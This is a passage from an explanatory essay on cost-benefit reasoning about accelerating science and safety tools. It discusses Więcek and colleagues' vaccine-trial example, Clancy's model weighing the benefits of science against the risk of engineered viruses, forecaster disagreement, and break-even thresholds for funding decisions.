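Więcek and colleagues also worked through an example in which the decision to invest is made in advance. Suppose a vaccine has a 33% chance of success, and a new way of running trials has a 6% chance of saving 30 days, a 3% chance of saving 60 and a 1% chance of saving 90. The method would then save 3,300 lives on average in the two countries. If it cost $100 million, that would be about $30,000 per life saved (the paper's figure of $300 is a slip). The method is a very good investment even though it has a 90% chance of saving no time.

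### When faster progress also brings danger

Speeding up a vaccine programme brings forward almost nothing harmful. Science as a whole is a harder case, because it makes people richer and healthier but may also let small groups engineer deadly viruses. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) models this case by comparing the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. In the second world, people lose a year's discoveries, but the period of danger from engineered viruses also begins a year later.

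Clancy explains the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger, with a chance *d* of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the cost is 2*d* lifetimes. The benefit goes to the grandchild, whose life is better by about 0.125% because of higher income and by 0.261% because of better health. The two sides balance when

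*d* = (0.125% + 0.261%)/2,

or about 0.2%. Science is worth the danger if new viruses kill fewer than one person in 500 each year.

In the full model, this threshold falls to about 0.13% to 0.15%. Clancy estimates the actual danger from a tournament in which 170 superforecasters and specialists debated such risks. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra death rate of about 0.002% a year, and the biosecurity experts' about 0.04%, both well below the threshold. In Clancy's preferred version, a dollar spent on science does 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

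The result is much less certain if extinction is possible. The experts' implied risk of extinction is more than 140 times the superforecasters'. If the experts are right, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values humanity's long-term future at more than 100 to 500 years of present welfare, but that threshold rises to 20,000 to 100,000 years if the superforecasters are right.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Those most worried about AI also put the chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, at 0.14% by 2100, against 0.01% among the least worried. That gap looks more like general pessimism than knowledge. These arguments are reasonable, but only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, and predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting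 pandemics.

Faster progress could also make people safer by shortening the dangerous period. If that period would otherwise begin in 10 years and end in 40, doubling the pace of all the relevant science would make it begin in 5 and end in 20, so people would spend 15 years in danger instead of 30. This reduces the total danger from a state risk whose yearly level stays the same, but not from a step risk, which people would face sooner and with less preparation.

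Clancy's other argument for speed is that faster growth widens the lead of large organisations over small groups. If small groups are ten years behind, raising growth from 2% to 3% a year raises the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities by about 10%. This is true even if most new technologies favour attackers, as long as only small groups want to attack. A single jump in technology helps defenders only until small groups get the same technology.

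When Clancy assumed that better science would slightly reduce the yearly danger as well as bring it forward, the estimated value of science rose by 6% using the experts' figures and hardly at all using the superforecasters'. This reduction in danger is therefore a weak reason to speed up everything, and a team that can speed up defence alone doesn't need that reason.

Clancy's method can be applied to an AI tool, especially the step of asking how large the danger would have to be to change the decision. The numbers would need to be replaced, because Clancy assumes that discoveries take 74 years to improve the average person's life, while a tool's head start may last eight months.

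### Which inputs matter most?

In the example with ranges, the monthly risk accounts for 53% of the uncertainty on the logarithmic scale, the months gained for 33% and the share prevented for 13%. If a funder learned the exact number of months gained, the uncertainty would shrink from a factor of 6.7 either way to a factor of 4.7. The monthly risk is usually the largest source of uncertainty because informed people disagree about it so much, as they did in Clancy's tournament, whereas estimates of a tool's lead seldom differ by more than a factor of three.

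A team can measure several inputs now, including the tool's lead and how long the first few users take to adopt it. To estimate the share prevented, the team can try the tool on past cases, such as outbreaks that health authorities noticed late, although a model's training data may include how those ended. The team can also count its rivals, and it knows its own costs. Nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened, or the date the tool would have arrived anyway.

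Some decisions don't depend on the chance of a disaster. Suppose two tools address the same danger in a close race. Extra work would bring the first tool forward by three months, and the tool would prevent half of the harm if it arrived in time. The second could come six months sooner but would prevent only a fifth of the harm. Speeding up the first is worth 9.9% × 50%, or about 5% of the expected harm, and speeding up the second is worth 19.1% × 20%, or 3.8%. If both speedups cost the same, the first is the better choice whether the chance of a disaster is 1% or 20%.

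The chance of a disaster matters again when the funder compares different dangers or considers keeping the money, but even then a break-even figure may be enough. If the first tool's speedup costs $2 million and the disaster would cost $100 billion, the work is worthwhile when the chance is above about 0.04%. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 20% can then agree to pay for the work.
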